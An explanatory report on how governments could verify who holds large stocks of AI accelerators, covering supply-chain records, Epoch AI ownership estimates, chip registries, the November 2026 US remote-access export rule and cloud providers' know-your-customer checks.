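# Reporting and verification of large AI chip holdings by suppliers, cloud providers and financiers

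## AI accelerators, their holders and the firms that see them change hands

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs are the best-known examples, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A single chip draws about a kilowatt at full load, and Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI computing power exists and who has it.

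Governments have begun to regulate AI chips, and to do so they need to know who holds them. They can ask the holder, meaning the firm that owns or controls the chips, and they can also ask the firms it does business with, such as the seller, the data-centre landlord or the lender. Asking these other firms is called third-party reporting, and tax authorities have long relied on it. For example, an employer reports the wages it pays, and the worker's own return has to match. Governments and researchers have proposed versions of this for AI chips, so that a firm which declares fewer accelerators than it has would contradict another firm's records. How far that could work depends first on what those other firms can know.

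### From the designer to the remote user

Nvidia designs Blackwell chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that fabricates nearly all leading accelerators, makes the silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron ships high-bandwidth memory to TSMC, which joins memory and logic into one package. TSMC therefore knows whose design it is making and how many chips it has made. This information helps establish how many chips exist but is almost no help in learning where they end up.

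The outside contractors that do some of the industry's packaging and testing are in the same position. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, set out procedures for both kinds of firm to check the designer that placed the order in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), if the designer of an advanced chip lacks "approved" or "authorized" status, a foundry or packager starts by presuming that the chip is controlled.

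Nvidia knows the chip's serial number and its first buyer, but that buyer is often a server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, and the firm that will run the chip is one or two sales further on. For those later customers, Nvidia's public accounts use an estimate based on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. Around a fifth of its revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, and Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data-centre part of that revenue was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Epoch AI relies on these disclosures for its own figures. Nvidia may well know more about particular orders than it publishes, but it infers at least some of what it knows about end customers.

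The server maker installs the chip in a machine with eight chips or a rack with 72, and can record which serial numbers went into which machine. It also has a delivery address. A distributor or systems integrator, if there is one, has an invoice, another delivery address and whatever the customer chose to say about the end use. After delivery, neither firm sees the machine again unless it comes back for repair.

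A chip's owner can know its serial number, location and purchase price. If the owner borrowed against its chips, the lender has the loan terms and would normally want a description of the collateral, since it could lose money if the collateral disappeared.

The data centre may belong to yet another company. In colocation, a tenant brings its own servers and rents space, power and cooling. The landlord may not know the chips' serial numbers, but it knows the tenant and can estimate the number of chips from the tenant's metered electricity use. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, disclosed its GPU count and power capacity for the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. Between those dates it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or about 1,472 watts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the surrounding equipment. A landlord could divide a tenant's power by a figure like this to estimate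 its GPU count, but it would have to know the model, since Epoch AI puts the newer B300 at about 2,258 watts on the same basis.

The remote user comes last and may be on another continent. The cloud company knows the account holder and how much computing power the account rents, but it may not know who is behind the account. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft, for instance, rents capacity from "neoclouds" (newer, smaller cloud companies that mostly serve AI) and rents it on to its own customers. The neocloud's customer is then Microsoft, and the neocloud cannot see which firm is training a model on the chips.

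So the serial number, the address and the end user sit with different firms, and quite possibly no firm has all three.

### Owning, housing, controlling and using

Several firms can be said to hold the same chips. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own the site, wholly or in part. Oracle is reportedly buying all of the chips, and OpenAI uses them but has no ownership stake, as far as Epoch AI can tell. Oracle also controls the chips, in the sense that it runs the machines and could cut a customer off. If Oracle had instead leased the chips from a finance company, the finance company would own them, Crusoe would house them, Oracle would control them and OpenAI would use them. If a form then asked each firm how many accelerators it owned, all but the finance company could truthfully answer zero.

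Some of the heaviest users of AI chips own almost none. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers were using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The estimate is 1.74 million for OpenAI, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and 1.19 million for Anthropic, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Both rented nearly all of it, so a reporting duty that fell only on owners would have required these two developers to report almost nothing. One developer can also supply another. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

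Epoch AI's ownership figures assign rented chips to the cloud company and jointly owned chips to the technology company that runs them. Epoch AI describes this as an informal standard and advises against using the figures for financial analysis. A legal reporting duty would need a stricter standard, including a rule for joint ventures. For example, outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2, and without such a rule, xAI and the investors could both honestly omit the same chips from their reports, or both include them.

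### Two units of computing power

A plain count of chips is not much use either, since one Blackwell has roughly the computing power of two and a half H100s. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed (trillions of operations per second) × bit length of the operation

The legal text counts multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, which matches how makers quote speed on data sheets. It then multiplies the result by the bit length, because chips run faster on shorter numbers. Halving the length roughly doubles the speed, so the product stays about the same whichever speed the maker advertises.

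Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. The main US control category for advanced chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's, and has a second test that starts at 1,600, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

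Aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises, has a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. In H100s that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

or about 760 chips. At the 2022 release price they would cost around $26 million, and at CoreWeave's 1,472 watts each they would need about 1.1 megawatts. In Blackwells the same power takes about 300 chips, a little over four racks. A "large" holding in the sense of this rule would fit in one corner of an ordinary data hall.

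Epoch AI calculates its unit, the H100-equivalent, in nearly the same way. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Both units measure theoretical peak speed, but chips also differ in memory, bandwidth and software stability. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

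### Who holds the world's accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that five American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figures below for Google and for Chinese companies come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Those for the other four hyperscalers are Epoch AI figures reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

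| Holder | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 3.1 to 4.5 million for its TPUs alone |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | |
| Meta | 2.25 million | |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 5% of the world total | |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 811,000 to 866,000 |
| xAI | about 550,000 | |

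Google's 5 million is roughly a quarter of the world total, which puts that total near 20 million.

These are estimates that an outsider can make from financial and electricity data. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips from the company's revenue and average chip prices. Nvidia says that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half between companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the split against each company's capital spending. The analysts estimated Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. Holding that share constant would have meant that Nvidia took a shrinking part of Meta's capital budget in 2025, during a building boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%. It estimated Microsoft's share at 21% and Amazon's and Google's at about 9% each.

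Epoch AI also corrects for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. To get ranges, Epoch AI runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible values, and reports the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles.

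Estimates for other holders use different evidence. The CoreWeave estimate relies mainly on disclosed power capacity, which is why its range is so narrow. The xAI estimate relies mainly on a site-by-site study of two data centres. The estimates assign all of Google's and Amazon's own chips to the company that designed them, which was a safe assumption through 2025.

The resulting estimates are probably reliable for the ranking and the rough proportions, but much less so for any one company's purchases in a given year. Meta, one of the most closely watched buyers in the world, announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year. The research firm Omdia later put Meta's purchases at 224,000, more than 100,000 fewer. Both figures could be right, because Meta never said whether it met the plan and Omdia's figure may have covered only part of the year.

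About 17% of the world total, something over 3 million H100-equivalents, is left after subtracting the hyperscalers, official Chinese purchases, CoreWeave and xAI. Epoch AI calls this group "Other" and knows of no full breakdown. A second calculation gives a similar share, since Nvidia supplies about two thirds of the world's computing power and Epoch AI names no owner for roughly a quarter of that. Neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of the remainder. They overlap heavily with the projects Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", which governments champion but companies mostly own. The group also includes research laboratories, ordinary businesses and Tesla, which says it has 120,000 H100-equivalents.

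Some of the compute in "Other" is in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a fifth of "Other", and the top of the range is nearly half. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies.

The remainder is large enough to contain more than 4,000 separate holdings at the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. It is also sensitive to small mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips properly, which had inflated "Other" by around a million H100-equivalents, more than CoreWeave's whole fleet. Epoch AI published the correction and makes its data public, but current outside estimates are too imprecise to reveal a firm hiding a thousand chips, or even fifty thousand.

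Location is even harder to establish, and the ownership figures do not cover it. By September 2026, a tracker of individual sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with only an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. Customs records show location by country. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

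All of the ownership figures are a year old, and the market is changing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The set of owners is changing too. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke of a gigawatt for 2026. Epoch AI converts a gigawatt to about 600,000 chips, which would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Oracle had at the end of 2025.

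### What the reports would be for

The most immediate use of reporting on chip holdings is to enforce export controls. A government that bars certain buyers from advanced chips needs to know whether the chips are still at the location on the licence or invoice. Now that renting can substitute for buying, it also needs to know who is using the chips remotely and who the user's ultimate parent is, meaning the company at the top of the chain of ownership.

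Overseeing frontier AI developers, the firms that train the most capable models, requires different information. Several governments already impose legal requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. To tell which developers could exceed such a threshold, an authority would want to know the total computing power available to each, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. For OpenAI, that would mean adding up reports from at least Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

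The remaining use, verifying a treaty, is hypothetical for now. If states agreed to limit how many accelerators they or their companies hold, each would want assurance that the others had declared everything. That would require counting all the chips ever made, starting at the foundry end of the supply chain, and comparing the total with the number declared. A thousand missing chips might not matter much under a treaty with high limits, but they could be the entire subject of an export control case.

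In all three uses, the holder's own declaration is least reliable in the cases that matter most. A firm with nothing to hide will probably fill in the form correctly, apart from honest mistakes about joint ventures, but one that has sent its chips somewhere illegally or wants to stay under a threshold has every reason to falsify it. An authority with nothing to compare the form against will not notice. In a current allegation that fits this pattern, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia, a discrepancy that can be found only by comparing the order with the inventory.

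Customs data show the same effect between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, a gap that appears only when the two records are compared. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. It does not prove smuggling, because trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port.

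## The case for reports from suppliers

Few companies sell leading AI chips, so a government could track most of the trade by collecting their sales records. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Convergence Analysis, 2024) makes this case. At the time, Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Dozens of other organisations designed such chips, but most kept them and sold cloud access instead. The US government could therefore have registered almost every high-end chip on sale by working with two or three companies.

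Others had already suggested tracking chips, for different reasons. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed inspecting chips to verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and monitoring the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of chips without the inspectors knowing. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) recommended a chip registry. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues took up the idea of an international registry in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain.

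Suppliers have other advantages as reporters besides their small number. They already record an invoice and a delivery address for each sale, before the buyer has had a chance to hide the chips. If a supplier left a sale out of its reports, the revenue would still be in its accounts. Suppliers also control access to the next generation of chips, which gives a government some influence over foreign buyers through a company at home.

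The market is a little less concentrated than it was in 2024, because Google now sells TPUs to firms such as Anthropic. A registry would have to add Google and Broadcom to its list of reporters, and probably Amazon, but the list would still be short. For the chips that Google and Amazon keep, the supplier's report would just be the holder's own declaration. Huawei and the other Chinese designers would be missing, since they have no reason to report their sales to Washington.

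### How a chip registry would work

A chip registry is a record of which firm holds which accelerators and where. The firms involved would update it at each of these points in a chip's life:

1. **Manufacture.** The maker gives the chip a unique identifier and registers it, along with the model and its computing power. The foundry and the packager know how many chips they made, so the registry can check that the maker has not left any out.
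2. **First sale.** The seller reports the buyer, the delivery address, the date and the identifiers. If the buyer is a server maker, it then reports which chips went into which machines and who bought those.
3. **Resale.** The old owner reports the sale and the new owner confirms it. Until then the chip stays under the old owner's name. An owner that moves a chip to another site reports the new address.
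4. **Retirement.** The owner reports that it has scrapped or destroyed the chip, with evidence. Without evidence, declaring a chip dead would be an easy way to hide it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the fullest version of the scheme, which has two records. For a global supply registry, chipmakers and foundries would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body. A chain-of-custody record would track each chip after it left the factory, using a cryptographic identifier built into the hardware or tied to its firmware. Inspectors would compare the entries with factory output logs, shipping documents and the purchase records of large cloud companies.

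Al Ramiah and colleagues want this as part of a "pause button" that could stop dangerous training runs anywhere in the world, so they need much more complete records than an export-control agency would. They expect this to be hard because factories make millions of these chips a year, the chips are easy to carry, and most are used for ordinary commercial purposes. They warn that chain-of-custody records could end up "symbolic" unless customs officers check shipments against the registry and auditors visit data centres.

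The registry exposes a missing holding through simple bookkeeping. For each holder and each model of chip,

closing stock = opening stock + receipts − transfers − retirements

where receipts are chips that came in and transfers are chips that went to another firm. The authority works out the closing stock from the reports and compares it with what the holder declares. Here is the calculation for an invented cloud company over one year:

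| Entry | H100s | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 4,000 | last year's closing stock |
| Receipts | + 1,600 | server makers' sales reports |
| Transfers | − 500 | the company, confirmed by the buyer |
| Retirements | − 100 | the company, with a recycler's certificate |
| Expected closing stock | 5,000 | |
| Declared closing stock | 3,800 | the company |
| Missing | 1,200 | |

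At a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 each, the 1,200 missing chips come to about 19 million aggregate TPP, well above the 12 million threshold in the current US rule. The gap alone does not prove the company is hiding anything. It may have forgotten to report a building, or a server maker may have reported a delivery that the company sent back. But the registry holds the identifiers of the missing chips, so an inspector can ask to see them.

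A dishonest company trying to close the gap cannot change the receipts, because those figures come from its suppliers, so it has to inflate the entries that reduce its stock. For example, it could claim to have scrapped 1,300 chips instead of 100, or to have sold 1,700 instead of 500. The buyer's confirmation and the recycler's certificate make this harder, because the company would then need an accomplice, or a shell company to pose as the buyer.

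The same bookkeeping works for the whole world. Every chip one firm transfers is received by another, so the transfers cancel out when the authority adds up every holder's balance. The total should equal all the chips ever made minus those retired, and the foundries' records provide a separate count of the chips made. If smugglers had taken some, the total would fall short, and the authority could use the missing chips' identifiers to find the last firm that reported having them.

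An error in the opening stock is much harder to find. Suppose the cloud company had 2,000 more H100s when the registry began and never declared them. It could report every later delivery, sale and retirement accurately, and the books would still balance each year because the 2,000 chips would be missing from both sides.

### The US rule of November 2026

The United States has adopted a much narrower duty on suppliers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it binds companies while BIS is still taking comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

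The rule deals with renting chips. Since 2023, US suppliers have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The same company could apparently still rent those chips in a data centre in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing capacity was not an export.

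A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it has "knowledge" that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Restricted companies are those headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability. The threshold equals about 760 H100s or, by the article's count, only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

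The threshold counts only the computing power that restricted companies can use, regardless of the size of the shipment or the data centre. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold. An operator with 2,000 that rented 800 to the same company would be above it, and its supplier would need a licence to send it even ten more chips.

BIS has also reinterpreted a 2023 control on exports "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the agency now holds that this control has always covered data centres where a restricted company uses more than half the computing power. Under this reading, a supplier to a data centre with 400 H100s would need a licence if a Chinese company was going to rent 300 of them, even though 300 is far below the new threshold. BIS advises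 companies that broke the control under this reading to report themselves.

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work and operate as a single pool, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. The link can be purely digital. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Japan, and the operator runs the two sites as one system, the total is 1,000 and the supplier needs a licence. A server maker delivering to the Japanese site therefore has to find out about the operator's network and its customers at the Malaysian site.

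The new rule classifies customers by their ultimate parent, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. US controls on chip sales have used this test since November 2023, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters in May that the test applies wherever the subsidiary is. The new rule extends the test to rentals and also covers indirect customers. As A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, the rule also covers computing power if the renter has no Chinese owner but trains or supplies models for a Chinese company.

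To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, which establish who the operator's customers are and who owns them. The checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The supplier keeps these records and produces them when BIS asks, so BIS does not routinely receive information about the data centre's customers.

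If a data centre operator refuses to provide the information, or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. This is probably the strongest part of the rule for anyone who wants suppliers to act as reporters, since an operator that stays silent may lose its next delivery. The presumption works less well against an operator that lies, because a false but plausible customer list leaves the supplier with a complete file and no reason to stop the shipment.

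The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting more than the threshold to a restricted company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs authorisation. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their customers of this in writing, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. Operators that were already renting out that much have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence.

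**Monthly reports.** Another part of the rule comes closer to a registry. BIS regards Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places from which buyers are especially likely to divert chips, and it now requires a licence for advanced chips going to or changing hands within any of the five. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the transaction. The report is due by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review (2026) lists what it has to contain:

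- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the product's export-control classification, its name and its stock-keeping code (the seller's catalogue number)
- the TPP, the quantity and the date

Suppose a server maker delivers 1,000 B200s to the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company in December. By the first business day of January, the server maker has to tell BIS who the subsidiary is, who owns it, what the chips were and where they went. Each B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so BIS can work out that the subsidiary has gained about 36 million aggregate TPP, three times the threshold in the data-centre part of the rule. The server maker has a good reason to file, because otherwise it loses the exemption and has shipped without a licence.

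BIS can calculate the subsidiary's receipts by adding up these reports month by month. It will also learn of some transfers, because a resale within Malaysia needs either another report or a licence. So BIS should have a record of every lawful delivery of advanced chips in the five countries, with a few exceptions.

The reports describe transactions, so they leave out the rest of the balance, which is the chips that the subsidiary already had and the chips that it scraps. They also have no field for serial numbers, at least according to National Law Review's list. If 200 of the B200s turned up in Shenzhen, BIS could not match them to the December report without checking the server maker's own records.

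The geographical gap is even larger. A routine sale to a data centre in Germany or Japan requires no monthly report. The data-centre control does not cover chips installed in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. These reports could help to catch diversion from Southeast Asia, but an authority would learn almost nothing from them about the total computing power available to OpenAI or Anthropic.

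A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Jakarta Post's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) attributes the story to the Financial Times, which cited three people familiar with the matter, and adds that Reuters could not immediately verify it. The halt may last only until the companies work out how to comply. If the report is right, an instruction from one chip designer was enough to interrupt deliveries to four countries, including to customers that had done nothing wrong.

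### Checks at the foundry and the laboratory

A registry that begins with the chip's maker also depends on knowing who the makers are. A company that cannot buy advanced chips could design its own, have a foreign foundry make them and describe them as something harmless. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to prevent this with its January 2025 due-diligence rule, under which foundries and packagers start by presuming that an advanced chip is controlled.

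BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) describes three ways they could overcome that presumption. The designer could have "approved" status, which BIS grants after a review, or "authorized" status, which depends on criteria in the rule. Alternatively, if an approved packaging company was involved, certain firms could attest to the finished chip's characteristics. BIS has given designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, and those who apply later may count as authorized for 180 days.

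The November 2026 rule narrows these options for designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is located, in China, certain other countries of concern or the five countries with the new licence requirement. For these designers, a foundry can generally no longer rely on an attestation about the finished chip, and the designer has to be approved or authorized. National Law Review advises foundries and packagers to screen their customers again, checking where both the designer and its parent are located.

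These checks would help make a registry's first entry complete, since a chip that a foundry makes under a false description would otherwise never be counted. They would not help find the chip's later owners.

In January 2026, a separate rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how the agency judges applications to export some lower-performance chips to China. BIS now decides these applications case by case instead of presuming a refusal. The rule requires, among other things, that the recipient have adequate security procedures and that an independent third party test the chips in the United States to verify their performance.

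The laboratory examines the product itself, while a seller or a landlord mostly has paperwork. An exporter that described a powerful chip as a weaker one would have to get it past the laboratory's test. But the test takes place before export, so it can confirm what the product is but not who is using the chips in China six months later.

### Resale, old chips and foreign resellers

Suppliers' records become much less useful once a chip changes hands again. In November 2026, a server with 72 restricted Nvidia chips, made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, was reportedly found in a Shanghai data centre. CNA's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) says that Gigabyte traced the server to a customer in Malaysia but does not know how it got from there to Shanghai.

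Supporters of a registry could fairly cite this case. Gigabyte's records identified the last known buyer, the firm investigators would want to question. With a full registry, the 72 chips would have stayed under that buyer's name until someone else confirmed receiving them, and a routine inspection might have found them missing earlier. But nobody looked up the sale until someone found the server in Shanghai. The Malaysian customer was best placed to report where the chips went next, and it would have had little reason to report an illegal transfer. Supplier reports also depend on suppliers being honest, which the cases of Megaspeed and Supermicro put in doubt.

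Chips sold before any registry existed are a problem that shrinks over time. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year, these chips would make up 38% of the world's computing power after one year (1 ÷ 2.6), 15% after two and 6% after three, even if nobody scrapped any. A 6% share might be tolerable for a treaty that limits each country's total, but not for export control, because the old chips would still exist. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025 are enough for about 26,000 separate holdings at the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

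An authority could reconstruct part of that opening stock from old invoices. US export rules require exporters to keep records for five years, and the H100 came out in 2022, so exporters should still have the paperwork for all their H100 sales abroad. From 2027 they can start to discard the earliest records. A government considering a registry could order companies now to keep them, at very little cost.

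Foreign resellers are probably the most serious difficulty for a registry run by one country. The US government has long required American firms to report transfers of defence equipment, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign firms report a sale between them. It suggested expanding the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. A reseller that failed to report could then lose access to American chips. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to this as overreach and surveillance.

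The November 2026 rule partly does this. It covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and it still applies after a manufacturer abroad builds the chips into a server. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule binds anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, though the law firm doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for all of this.

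Even where the law is clear, the main penalty for a foreign reseller is the loss of future supplies. That should matter a great deal to a cloud company that plans to buy new chips every year, but hardly at all to a trading company set up for a single deal. Convergence Analysis predicted that a registry enforced worldwide would reduce smuggling immediately, but the prediction depends on both kinds of reseller filing reports and on BIS having enough staff to compare them. Convergence Analysis described the agency as severely underfunded in 2024, and noted that a president could order it to set up a registry but only Congress could normally provide the money.

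## The case for reports from cloud providers and data centre operators

A supplier usually has little information about a chip after delivery, when the data-centre operator takes over tracking it. To run its service and bill customers, a cloud company has to know which machines are in which hall, which have failed and which customer is using the rest. It typically bills by the chip-hour (one chip rented for one hour). It could therefore report both how many chips it has today and who used them last month.

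Operators' reports would also cover the old chips that a sales registry misses, since an H100 bought in 2022 may be running next to one bought last week.

The bills provide a check on the inventory. The invented cloud company in the registry example had 5,000 H100s and declared 3,800. In a 30-day month, 3,800 chips can supply at most

3,800 × 720 hours = 2,736,000 chip-hours

If the company invoiced its customers for 3,200,000 chip-hours, it must have had at least 4,444 chips. To hide the difference, it would also have to hide revenue, and its customers have their own copies of the invoices. The actual number of chips may be higher, because idle chips and chips the company uses itself do not appear on invoices.

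### Reporting chips and reporting customers

The term "cloud reporting" often covers two different duties: operators declaring their own computing power and its location, and operators reporting customers that rent large amounts of it. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the first duty would require Oracle to report a very large holding of chips, but only the second would require it to name OpenAI as the customer using them.

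The distinction matters for catching under-reporting. A cloud company that declares its own chips is the holder, so the authority is back to relying on the holder's word and needs suppliers' records to check it. A cloud company that reports a customer is a third party, and the authority can compare its report with the customer's own declaration. What an operator could report also depends on its business:

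| Operator | About its own chips | About its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that owns its chips | Number, model and location | Name, chips rented and hours used |
| Colocation landlord | Usually has none | Tenant's name, floor space and power |
| AI developer with its own data centre | Number, model and location | Has none |

### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies check their largest customers much as banks check account holders. The provider would keep a running total of the operations each customer could have performed:

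operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × time

A cloud provider can calculate a customer's total computing use from billing records, without looking at the customer's code or data. The provider would have to complete its checks before that total reached a threshold set by the government, and Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold.

If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the figure the US government chose in 2023 for reports on training runs, a customer renting 20,000 H100s would set off the warnings after 29 and 47 days and reach the threshold after 58. This assumes that each chip runs at its peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Real workloads run well below peak speed, so the provider would check the customer somewhat early, which does little harm. A customer that had still not passed the checks at the threshold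 would lose access.

Egan and Heim expect few surprises. A customer that wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, and they think most customers will use either far less than the threshold or far more.

The checks would cover the customer's legal name, proof of incorporation, directors and beneficial owners. Egan and Heim cite the US definition of a beneficial owner as a person who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. The provider would also ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer was subletting any of it. It would compare the answers with company registries and sanctions lists, and look for warning signs such as an unclear source of money or large data flows to a country of concern. It would keep records of the customers it refused as well as those it accepted.

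Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would tell the government only about customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. That spares ordinary customers, but it is poorly suited to finding under-reported holdings. To check a developer's declaration, an authority needs the provider's figure for that developer, even if the developer is a well-known American company with no warning signs. The scheme would have providers collect the right information, but a government would still have to require them to submit it.

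Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expanded the idea into four roles for providers:

- **Securers** protect customers' models and data from theft.
- **Record keepers** log who used how much computing power.
- **Verifiers** check customers' identities and what they say about their use.
- **Enforcers** cut off customers that break the rules.

They treat reporting as a separate step. In many cases they would have the provider keep its records and hand them over only in response to a legal request. They would have it report routinely on activities such as very large training runs.

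Record keeping and verification are the provider roles most relevant to chip holdings. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read several providers' privacy policies to learn what data providers already collect. They concluded that a customer would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify the number of chips it rented and the hours it used them. Names, billing addresses and other identity details are easier to fake. A provider's report would therefore be good evidence of how many chips a customer rented, but weaker evidence of the customer's identity.

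Providers can sometimes also tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, because the two produce different patterns of network traffic and power use. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished AI workloads across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. They warn that it was trained on fairly standardised examples, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. But a report on holdings does not depend on classifying workloads, because it counts the chips a customer has the use of, whatever they are used for.

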